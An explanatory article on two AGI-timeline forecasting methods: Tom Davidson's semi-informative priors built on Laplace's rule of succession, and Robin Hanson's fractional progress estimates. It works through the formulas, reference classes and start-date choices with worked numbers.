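# Semi-informative priors and fractional progress estimates for AGI timelines

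## What the two methods estimate

Semi-informative priors and fractional progress estimates are two methods of forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, software that can do any mental work a person can do. Neither method requires the forecaster to know how engineers will build it. A semi-informative prior uses the length and scale of the research effort so far, and its lack of success, to estimate the probability that AGI will arrive in each future year. A fractional progress estimate takes an expert's opinion of how much of the distance to human ability a field has covered in a known number of years, and extrapolates that pace to estimate when the field will cover the rest.

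### The two questions

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the start of AI research. Once a year, this person is told the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years worked and computation used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability it would be reasonable for this person to assign, in 2021, to AGI existing by some later year, mostly using the end of 2036.

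The isolated person has common sense and general knowledge. They know that a serious academic field set out to build AGI, that science and engineering have produced many important technologies over the past few centuries, and that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle. They know nothing about what AI research has achieved. Davidson excludes comparisons between AI systems and people, estimates of how much computation AGI would take, and AI researchers' forecasts. He also excludes any method for estimating what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come. In 2021, for example, the isolated person could not even cite the fact that the best systems were some way short of AGI as a reason to think it would not arrive before 2023.

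Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, set out to find that fraction in *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post. He asked experts how far their field had come in the last twenty years, as a percentage of the distance from where it stood then to human-level abilities. He later added that experts should judge the field as people conceived it twenty years ago, because anyone looking back could draw its borders around the areas where progress was great, which would inflate the answers. His own guess, for the probability-related areas he knew best, was 5–10%.

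Hanson's method consists of a judgement of how close AGI is, while Davidson's excludes such judgements. The same news can therefore push the two estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory released a system that did most office work but fell short of AGI. An expert answering Hanson's question would presumably raise the percentage. Davidson's isolated person would learn only that another year had passed without AGI, and would slightly lower the odds for the next year. If instead the number of AI researchers doubled but little came of it for a while, the isolated person would expect more chances of success, provided they counted research effort as well as years, while the expert would see no reason to change the percentage.

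| Evidence | Semi-informative prior | Fractional progress estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of effort so far | Yes, usually from 1956 | Only the years the expert looks back over |
| Number of researchers, computing power | Yes | No |
| How long other technologies took | Yes | No |
| What AI systems can do | No | Yes, through the expert's judgement |
| Whether progress is speeding up | Only growth in the inputs | Hanson asks, but the basic calculation ignores the answer |
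| **Form of the result** | A probability for every future year | A number of years |

### AGI and human-level AI

The two questions also have different endpoints. Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A program that could do everything an accountant does, but at ten times an accountant's salary, would therefore fall short. A single program or a collection of narrower ones working together could meet this definition.

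The endpoint in Hanson's question is human-level AI in a single field. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the future of AI, gives the wording of a later survey in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). The endpoint in that survey is software with "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". Under that wording, a program that takes dictation as well as a good typist brings speech recognition to human level, regardless of the state of robotics or how much the program costs to run.

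To estimate AGI's arrival from such fields, AI Impacts also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. It acknowledges that AGI could come earlier or later than this. A few fields might reach human level early and produce something that people would call AGI, or AGI might depend on fields that do not exist yet.

### Priors, reference classes and the outside view

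A prior is the probability a person holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and updating is revising that probability in response to the evidence. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when one knows only that she lives in New York City. The sensible guess is the average for women there. After learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, one guesses higher.

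Davidson's estimate is meant to serve as that opening guess. A reader who arrives at 5%, for example, can then ask whether everything else known about AI supports a higher or lower number. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that the estimate is, strictly speaking, already an update, because it accounts for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. He calculates the effect of that failure with a method based on Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for predicting the next outcome from a run of past ones. Statisticians call a prior "uninformative" when it assumes almost nothing about the subject. Davidson's is semi-informative because he adds some common sense and the record of comparable projects.

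Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called forecasting from comparable projects the outside view. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, when the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, he asked each member to privately write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The estimates clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and those he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten more years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

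The two-year guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself, such as the number of chapters left to write. Fox's answer was an outside view, a forecast based on how comparable cases had turned out. The earlier curriculum teams were the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to help estimate the probability of its outcome. Kahneman attributes the accuracy of Fox's figures to luck and claims only that a properly chosen reference class will give a roughly correct estimate.

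Choosing the right reference class is the hard part. A forecast of how a director's next film will do could be based on the director's earlier films or on other films of the same genre, and the two can disagree. In remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advises picking more than one class and comparing the statistics. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they don't, the forecaster needs to think more.

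Davidson takes much the same approach to AGI, but his comparisons are less direct than Fox's. Fox could recall several teams that had done the same job as Kahneman's. Nobody had built an AGI when Davidson wrote, so his reference classes contain other kinds of things, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop. Davidson says that choosing such cases and relating them to AGI takes highly subjective judgement.

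Hanson and Davidson use conflicting labels, which can mislead anyone who reads both. Hanson calls his projection from 5–10% to a date an "outside view calculation", while Davidson treats estimates of the "fraction of the way to AGI" as part of the inside view. Davidson's classification fits the original meaning of the terms better, because Kahneman's example of the inside view going wrong is an extrapolation much like Hanson's, which his team based on how long two chapters had taken and how many remained. Hanson's label still has some merit, since he ignores everybody's plans and looks only at the past pace.

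### From a fraction to a number of years

Hanson's percentage becomes a forecast through what AI Impacts calls naive extrapolation, or simple extrapolation: the assumption that the field will cover the remaining distance at its average past rate. If it covered a fraction f of the distance in t years, the whole distance takes t/f years. Subtracting the t years already spent leaves

remaining years = t/f − t = t(1 − f)/f

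If 5% of the distance was covered in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years and 380 remain. An answer of 10% leaves 180 years, 20% leaves 80, and 1% leaves 1,980. When the fraction is small, a modest difference of opinion changes the estimate greatly, so an expert who cannot decide between 5% and 10% is choosing between estimates of 380 and 180 years. Hanson described that range more loosely, as "at least a century" and possibly a great many centuries.

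The formula gives the number of years remaining from the date of the expert's answer. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies human-level performance in 2392, and anyone using that answer later has to subtract the years that have passed since 2012. The formula also assumes that progress continues at a constant pace. AI Impacts notes that if an expert has seen progress accelerate, and it keeps accelerating, human-level performance will come sooner than the formula implies.

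Kahneman's textbook project shows how sensitive the result is to the estimated fraction. After one year of work, the team expected to need two more, which implied that a third of the project was complete. The book took another eight years, so the correct fraction was one ninth. The team knew the project well and had already written two chapters, but its implied fraction was still three times too high.

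### When each method is the better tool

Davidson recommends extrapolating progress over using his own framework when people can identify the fraction of progress towards a goal at any moment. His examples include the number of transistors on a chip, which has grown at a fairly steady rate for decades, and US output per person. His framework would also be pointless for guessing the release date of the next iPhone if the company had already announced it. The framework is for cases of deep uncertainty, in which the evidence he allows suggests neither a particular date nor a latest possible one. This excludes the date of a British general election, because the law sets a deadline.

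Much therefore depends on whether anyone can tell how far along AI is. Two engineers who count the transistors on the same chip will agree, but there is no agreed unit for the distance to human ability. Two experts could accept all the same facts about what programs can do and still answer 5% and 20%, because one thinks the remaining problems are much harder. This is a serious weakness in Hanson's question, and his requirement that the people he asked have long experience in their field only partly makes up for it.

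Davidson lists leaving out evidence from current AI systems among the weaknesses of his method. Some people consider this the most important evidence there is. He also thought in 2021 that his near-term probabilities were too high, because the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI and his framework could not account for that. If systems came close to AGI, the same omission would make the near-term probabilities too low.

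### A short history

Hanson wrote his post in 2012 after a conference on uncertainty in AI, where he had put his question to a few others with twenty years in the field, and he kept adding researchers' answers until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers in a table. In 2016 AI Impacts put a version of the question to machine-learning researchers in a larger survey, this time without requiring twenty years' experience. A forerunner of Davidson's approach appeared in a 2013 working paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New Paper*. They tried to predict when people would gain a clear idea of how much progress remained before AGI, and so when a question like Hanson's would have a dependable answer. Davidson's report, which Hanson helped review, followed in March 2021. Davidson's colleague Ajeya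 Cotra was working on an inside-view forecast based on the computation needed to train a sufficiently capable system, and he meant his own forecast to approach the problem differently. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) later explained his method in diagrams for a wider audience.

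## Turning years of failure into a probability

The isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment knows that researchers tried to build AGI every year from 1956 to 2020 and failed each time. To turn that record into a probability, Davidson starts with a rule Laplace devised for a different question. The rule gives absurd answers when applied to a research project, so he generalises it by letting the forecaster choose two numbers that Laplace had fixed.

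### The sunrise problem

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the n days so far. The simplest method, taking the fraction of past days on which it rose, gives 100% even after three sunrises, which are too few to make a fourth certain. Epoch AI points out that the same method would give AGI a probability of zero, however few years people had spent trying to build it.

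Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability p of rising every day, and that before the first day, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

His answer follows without calculus. Picture p as a point dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. For each day, drop another point at random, and let the sun rise if that day's point lands to the left of p. This happens with probability p, as it should. The sun rises on all of the first n days only if p is the rightmost of n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the rightmost, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability of n + 1 sunrises in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of a sunrise tomorrow, given n so far:

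probability of another sunrise = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After three sunrises, it gives 4/5. One can get the same answer by adding two imaginary earlier days, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise. Davidson calls these imaginary days virtual observations, an idea he believes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced.

For AGI, each calendar year is a trial, and the outcome that keeps repeating is failure. After 64 failed years, the probability of another failure is 65/66, which leaves 1/66 for success. If the next year fails too, the probability of failure in the year after that is 66/67, and so on. The probability that all 16 years up to 2036 fail is

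65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

### Why Davidson rejects the 20%

Someone applying the same rule in 1956, before any failures, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance (10/11) of arriving within ten years. These estimates seem far too high, given that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

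The early optimism also inflates the estimate for 2036. Under Laplace's rule, past failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Davidson thinks there was already good reason for doubt in 1956, and a forecaster who had started with lower odds would have reached a lower estimate for 2036.

Other standard uninformative priors have similar problems. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of p close to 0 or 1, implies an 82% chance of AGI in the first ten years. A forecaster using the more extreme Haldane prior would become certain after a single failed year that AGI will never arrive.

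Davidson's second complaint is that the result of Laplace's rule depends on the length of a trial. The rule gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first ten years if a trial is two years instead of one, and a 99% chance if a trial is one month. There is no reason to prefer one of these lengths to another, so the choice shouldn't affect the answer.

This second fault barely changes the forecast for 2036, which is 19.5% with two-year trials, 19.8% with one-year trials and 20.0% with one-month trials. It matters mostly in the early years, when the starting odds still largely determine the forecast. One-month trials imply a 50% chance of success in the first month, which is even less plausible than a 50% chance in the first year.

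### The general rule

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the virtual observations. Suppose there are v virtual successes, and enough virtual failures for successes to make up a fraction 1/N of the total. That fraction is the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first trial. The total number of virtual observations is then vN. After n real failures, the total has grown to vN + n, and the number of successes is still v. The chance of success on the next trial is the fraction of successes:

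chance on the next trial = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1.

The formula separates the forecaster's initial belief, N, from the effect of the failures, n/v. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. With one virtual success, a traveller who initially gave rain a 1/2 chance each day now gives it 1/12. One who started at 1/50 now gives it 1/60, a much smaller change, because someone who expected little rain is not surprised by ten dry days.

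The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance of success on the next trial to 1/200 with one virtual success. Epoch AI notes that with ten virtual successes, the same failures reduce it only to 1/110.

Davidson decided against fixing the total number of virtual observations, successes and failures together, because the first-trial probability would then also affect how quickly the forecaster changes their mind. With 20 virtual observations, ten failures reduce a first-trial probability of 1/2 to 1/3, and one of 1/500 to 1/750. Someone who starts at 1/500 already expects ten failures, so seeing them is a poor reason to cut the probability by a third.

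### From one year to sixteen

A forecast for 2036 needs the chance of success in any of the next m trials. With one virtual success, the chance of failure on the next trial is (N − 1 + n)/(N + n). On the one after that, it is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). As before, each numerator cancels the previous denominator, and the chance that all m trials fail is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). Subtracting this from 1 gives

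chance of success within m trials = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's central value for N is 300, which he bases loosely on the record of other research projects. With 64 failed years behind and 16 ahead, the chance is

16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 = 4.2%

This is about a fifth of Laplace's figure, mostly because the starting odds are different. If the forecaster ignored the 64 failures and set n to zero, the estimate would be 16/315, or 5.1%, so the failures lower it by less than one percentage point. In Laplace's version, the failures lower the estimate from 16/17, or 94%, to 20%.

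Because of these failures, the formula with one virtual success also can't give more than 16/80, or 20%, for the 16 years after 2020, however high the first-trial probability. But the estimate can be arbitrarily close to zero if N is large enough.

A forecaster updating the estimate in 2026, who judges that nobody has built AGI yet, would count 70 years of failure, with ten years left until 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 10/379, or 2.6%. It has fallen because fewer years remain. The chance for the next year alone has barely changed, from 1/364 to 1/370.

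With one virtual success, N − 1 is the forecaster's initial median for the number of trials until success, because the chance of success within that many trials is (N − 1)/(2N − 2), or one half. A forecaster in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would give AGI even odds of arriving within 299 years, by 2255. Each year without AGI then adds one year to the median time remaining. By 2020 the median time remaining had risen to 363 years, and the median date had moved to 2383.

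### Months, years and continuous time

The formula also shows how to fix the problem with trial length. Its three quantities, N − 1, n and m, are all numbers of trials, so switching from years to months multiplies each by twelve, and the twelves cancel. This works only if the forecaster holds the median fixed in calendar time. Under Laplace's rule the median is always one trial, whether that trial lasts a month or two years, which is why the rule's early predictions change so much with trial length.

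Davidson's remedy is to derive the first-trial probability from the chance of success over a fixed period. Suppose a forecaster thinks there was a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years of effort. The first-trial probability is then 1/181 with yearly trials or 1/2,161 with monthly trials. Both versions give a 5.3% chance of AGI in the first ten years and, given no AGI by 2020, a 6.2% chance by 2036.

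Davidson divides time into trials because they are easier to explain and work with, though he agrees that a continuous version would be cleaner in theory. He makes the trials very small in his calculations. When he counts research effort instead of years, for example, he describes a trial as a 1% increase but calculates with increases of 0.01%. Making them smaller still doesn't change his results, which is a good answer to the objection that time is continuous and dividing it into trials is artificial. It doesn't support the separate assumption that every trial has the same chance of success.

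### The distribution behind the rule

Virtual observations are a convenient way to describe a beta distribution. The distribution is a curve from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible the forecaster finds each value of p, the unknown chance of success on each trial. Laplace's assumption that all values are equally likely gives a flat curve. More virtual successes concentrate the curve around the first-trial probability, while fewer spread it towards 0 and 1.

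When N = 300 and v = 1, the curve is highest at zero and falls from there. In 1956, the forecaster would have given a 26% chance that p was below 1/1,000 and a 5% chance that it was above 1/100. Each failed year multiplies the weight on every value of p by 1 − p, the chance of failing if that value is correct. After 64 failures, a value of 1/1,000 keeps 94% of its original weight, while a value of 1/10 keeps about 0.1%. Dividing all the weights by their total makes them add up to 1 again, and the result is another beta distribution with 64 more failures. The forecaster now gives a 30% chance that p is below 1/1,000 and a less than 3% chance that it is above 1/100. The 1/364 probability for the next year is the average of p over this new curve.

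The curve also determines what someone in 1956 should have expected for each later year. To arrive in the kth year, AGI has to fail to arrive in the first k − 1 years and then succeed. With one virtual success, the chance of this is

(N − 1)/[(N + k − 2)(N + k − 1)]

Statisticians call this a beta-geometric distribution. For N = 300, it gives a probability of 1/300 for the first year and about 1/1,200 for the 300th. Later years have lower probabilities because AGI may already have arrived by then and because, if it hasn't, the long run of failures suggests that it is harder than the forecaster thought.

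The decline is slow, so the distribution has a long tail. The table gives the chance, as judged at the outset, that AGI takes longer than a given number of years when the first-trial probability is 1/300. Davidson calculated similar figures for the first two columns. The last column assumes that the forecaster knows p is exactly 1/300 and so learns nothing from failure.

| Years of effort | 0.5 virtual successes | 1 virtual success | p known to be 1/300 |
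|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 71% | 67% | 61% |
| 300 | 58% | 50% | 37% |
| 600 | 45% | 33% | 13% |
| 1,200 | 33% | 20% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 17% | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 3% | under 0.001% |

Davidson finds the first two columns broadly acceptable but says he has no strong intuitions about such remote possibilities. It is hard to see what evidence could settle whether 3% or 12% is the better figure for 10,000 years.

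### Geometric and Pareto distributions

The last column of the table is a geometric distribution, which describes repeated attempts with a known chance of success, like throwing a die until it lands on six. It is the limit of Davidson's rule as the number of virtual successes grows, because n/v shrinks towards zero and the chance of success on the next trial stays at 1/N. Davidson rejects it because even 10,000 years of failure would not lower the forecaster's probability of success in the next year.

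The choice makes less difference to a near-term forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the geometric distribution gives a 5.2% probability of AGI by 2036, and one virtual success gives 4.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the figures are 15% and 8.9%.

In its simplest form, a Pareto distribution, or power law, implies that an effort that has gone T years without success has a t/(T + t) chance of succeeding in the next t years. After 64 years, the chance for the next 16 is 16/80, or 20%, almost the same as Laplace's answer. The two answers are close because Laplace's rule turns into exactly this distribution as time is divided into smaller and smaller trials.

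In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a Pareto distribution to predict when researchers will know how much progress remains before AGI, a moment they compared to a plane starting to taxi to the runway. Their arguments for the distribution included Laplace's rule and dimensional analysis. The dimensional argument is that if the time already spent is the only known duration, a forecast can depend only on multiples of it.

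MIRI quotes the conclusion that a Pareto distribution should make people emphasize short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. Suppose 60 years have passed without success and the median time remaining is another 60. The Pareto distribution gives a 14% chance of success in the next ten years, while a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives 0.6%.

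Davidson also credits Fallenstein and Mennen with an argument against the bell curve. In one example, the curve gives about a 4% chance of success in the year after the median date. If another 40 years pass without success, the chance for the next year rises to about 11%. A forecaster using the curve would therefore grow more confident the longer researchers failed, although repeated failure at a project of unknown difficulty should make the forecaster less confident.

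A Pareto forecast, however, depends only on the ratio between the time ahead and the time already spent. It gives the same chance of success in the next year after one year of failure as in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. Davidson thinks the first chance should be much lower, for the same reason he rejects Laplace's 50%. His own distribution resembles a Pareto distribution only when n/v is much larger than N. With his central inputs, that would take thousands of years of failure, enough to outweigh the forecaster's initial beliefs.

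Davidson expects that using any other reasonable distribution would change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two, as long as the forecaster kept the same views on how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure. He admits that his argument for this isn't conclusive. The exception he identifies is a distribution that treats AGI as especially likely or unlikely to arrive between 2020 and 2036. Someone relying only on the evidence he allows has no reason to choose such a distribution, but someone who has looked at what AI systems can do might have one.

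### When a latest date is known

The long tail becomes a problem if the forecaster is confident that AGI will arrive before some limit. With one virtual success, a forecaster who is 90% sure of success within m trials must set the median at m/9. Most of the probability then falls close to the start, even if the forecaster has no reason to put it there.

Davidson illustrates this with computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Suppose a forecaster is sure that developing AGI will take at least 10^20 FLOP and 90% sure that it will take no more than 10^40. Each tenfold increase is a trial, so there are 20 trials between the limits. The rule then implies a more than 50% chance of AGI by 10^23 FLOP, after only three trials, and a more than 75% chance by 10^29. A small increase in the forecaster's confidence in the upper limit,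 from 90% to 95%, raises the chance of success on the first trial from 31% to 49%.

No choice of N and v can spread the probability evenly between two limits. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI arriving in a particular trial falls to a quarter of its starting value by the median. For cases like this one, Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution, which gives each tenfold increase the same probability. In the example, each of the 20 steps would get 4.5%. For the same reason, his rule can't represent the opinion that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but is unlikely to arrive before or after.

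### "It has lasted this long, so expect as long again"

Laplace's rule also underlies the common shortcut that something that has gone on for Y years will probably go on for about another Y. With N = 2 and v = 1, the median number of trials remaining after n failures is n + 1, which is close to n. Someone reasoning this way in 2020 would have expected AGI after about another 64 years, around 2084.

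Davidson warns that the shortcut usually underestimates how long things last. He imagines someone seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for another month. Most buildings last far longer than that, and the person could have known this before the building went up. The general formula, which gives a median time remaining of N − 1 + n, takes such knowledge into account. If the typical building lasts 50 years, or 600 months, a building that has stood for one month should have about 601 months left.

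The shortcut also assumes one virtual success. Davidson finds 1 the most reasonable value but considers 0.5 plausible too, and says that using 0.5 would change the guess to another 2Y years. He bases the 2Y figure on the chance of the thing ending in the next year, which is about 1 in 2Y once the starting odds no longer matter. The median time remaining is longer, about 3Y years.

The shortcut works reasonably well for something that has already lasted much longer than anyone expected. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the median remaining wait after 3,000 years without AGI would be 3,299 years, close to the 3,001 given by Laplace's rule. After 64 years without AGI, the same assumptions give a median of 363 more years, compared with 65 under Laplace's rule.

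## Choosing the starting odds, the start date and the weight of failure

Making a forecast with the general rule requires choosing a first-trial probability, a number of virtual successes and a start date. As in the previous section, a trial is one calendar year of research. Davidson tested how much each choice matters by starting from Laplace's rule, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, and changing one input at a time. Halving the number of virtual successes lowered the estimate to 11%. A start date of 1800 lowered it to 7%, and a start date of 2000 raised it to 43%. Reducing the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/10,000 had the largest effect, lowering the estimate to well below 1%.

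### The first-trial probability

Few people have an opinion about the chance that a project will succeed in its very first year, so it helps to work backwards from a longer period, as in the earlier example of a 10% chance in 20 years. With one virtual success, a chance q of succeeding within m years implies a first-trial probability of 1/N, where

N = 1 + m(1 − q)/q

In Davidson's example, which uses invented data, researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, so N would be 61. He uses four reference classes, takes a number or a limit from each, and weighs them by how relevant they seem.

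Davidson most trusts the reference class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and several well-funded organisations are trying to build it, so he thinks it would be wrong to give the field a very low chance of succeeding within a century of sustained effort. A chance above 3% in the first 100 years implies a first-trial probability above about 1/3000, which is his lower limit. His conservative estimate is a 25% chance in 100 years, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance in 50 years, which implies 1/50.

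A list of successes leaves out the projects that failed, and Davidson tries to correct for this in his conservative estimate. His optimistic estimate of 1/50 seems too high even if one ignores the missing failures. If every project in the class succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, the first-trial probability would be about 1/76, so 1/50 would imply that AGI is easier than the typical success on the list.

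The next class, technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, is a check on such optimism. Suppose there are ten of these technologies, each of which would transform society. A forecaster who gives every one of them good odds will predict several transformations in the next decade. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5, or less than 1/200 per technology per year. The starting odds can be somewhat higher, because people have already worked on these technologies for some time without success, and he sets the limit at 1/100. If he expected fewer than 0.25 transformations in the decade, the limit would be 1/300. He considers this check highly relevant in principle, but he finds it hard to carry out cleanly and gives very little weight to the exact numbers.

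People sometimes object that AGI would have too large an impact to be realistic. Davidson quantifies this objection using a reference class of technologies that transformed work and society. He assumes that two such transformations have occurred, and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI must be less likely than a transformation of any kind, so its first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He finds this reference class somewhat informative. Its main weakness is that it has only two cases, and there may be no past technology with an impact comparable to AGI's.

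The last class is mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures take to be resolved, without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson has better data for this class than for any other, but he considers it the least informative because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

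Davidson didn't find it useful to combine the four classes with a formula. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, favoring the higher end, and chose 1/300, "perhaps higher", as his central estimate. The top of the range agrees well with the limits of 1/100 and 1/130. The bottom has less support, since no class yields 1/1000. It lies between the lower limit and the conservative estimate from the first class. Davidson thinks people could reasonably disagree with his figures for the individual classes by a factor of three or more, but that a final value below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify.

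The table shows what each value implies with one virtual success and a start date of 1956.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 33% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/500 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.52% |

Doubling the first-trial probability almost doubles the estimate for 2036 at the low end of the table, but adds much less at the high end, because 64 years of failure count more heavily against a forecaster who expected early success. Epoch AI's explanation of the method mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is his estimate for 2036 and about twelve times too high for a single year.

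### The number of virtual successes

Davidson recommends choosing how much weight to give to failure by comparing how far each weight would move the forecast and deciding which change looks reasonable. The table shows the chance a forecaster would give AGI in the next year after 50 and 100 years of failure, starting from a 1/100 chance in the first year.

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
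|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

The change in the top row seems much too large to Davidson. Someone who gives each year a 1% chance should not be very surprised by 50 failures, and has little reason to cut the chance to a sixth. The top row would make sense for a forecaster who believed from the start that AGI was either very easy or very hard, because 50 failures would rule out "very easy". But nothing in the evidence he allows suggests that those are the only two possibilities.

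He finds the change in the bottom row too small. If the annual chance really were 1/100, there would be only about a 37% chance of 100 failures in a row, so such a run should shift the forecast by more than a tenth. The bottom row would suit a forecaster who had learned from many very similar projects and therefore knew quite precisely how hard AGI was. He finds the changes most reasonable with one virtual success, and next most reasonable with 0.5. He would be surprised if many readers preferred a value far outside the range 0.5 to 2.

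Davidson credits the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his report, with connecting the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. AGI has loose links to several classes, which differ from one another and contain both easy and hard cases. If it clearly belonged to a single class whose members were all about equally difficult, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and should use many virtual successes. The loose links and the variety are a good reason to choose a low number, though they don't help to decide between 0.5 and 1.

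That decision makes little difference to the estimate for 2036. Using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers it from 8.9% to 6.4% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, from 4.2% to 3.6% with 1/300, and from 1.5% to 1.4% with 1/1000. These figures may exaggerate the effect, because the choice of first-trial probability is connected to the number of virtual successes. Suppose a forecaster is convinced that AGI had roughly even odds of arriving in the field's first century. That belief implies a first-trial probability of 1/100 with one virtual success and closer to 1/50 with 0.5, so the estimate falls only from 8.9% to 8.0%.

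The number of virtual successes matters more for distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, going from 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. Very low values also have a large effect at any date. Using 0.1 virtual successes would reduce the 8.9% estimate for 2036 to 2.0%, whereas using ten would raise it only to 14%. The effect is uneven because adding virtual successes can at most cancel the effect of past failures, while removing them can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to zero.

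### The start date

Failures before the start date are supposed to be very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. The obvious start date is 1956, but one could also argue for 1945, the date Davidson gives for the first digital computer, or for about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.

He also considers a start date of 2000. He estimates that around then, $1 billion could first buy machines capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, a colleague's median estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. This date fits awkwardly with the rest of the method, because the isolated person isn't supposed to use estimates of how much computation AGI needs.

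At the other extreme, one could start counting in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate parts of their work since the first societies, and AGI would automate all of it. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for each start date and four first-trial probabilities, assuming one virtual success.

| Start date | Starting at 1/50 | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1000 |
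|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

In the top row, nearly 7,000 years of failure outweigh every starting assumption. The calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the 1990s. Technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so failure then is much weaker evidence about the prospects for AGI now.

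Davidson corrects for this by counting each early year as only a fraction of a modern one. He tries three ways of setting the fraction: the world's population in that year, the growth of the world economy, and the growth of French output per person as a stand-in for technological progress. He chose France because it has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. In each version, the average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then shrink to 168 trials by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by technological progress. These are the resulting estimates for 2036:

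| First-trial probability | No trials before 1956 | Weighted by population | Weighted by economic growth | Weighted by technological progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 6.4% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

So even someone who takes ancient attempts seriously should end up between 1% and 7%. The weights are rough. For example, French output per person probably understates ancient progress, because better technology then often led to a larger population rather than a richer one. All three measures also rise steeply towards the present, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that any of them is right. But they do show that the estimate of 0.2% depends on giving ancient and modern years equal weight, which is very hard to defend.

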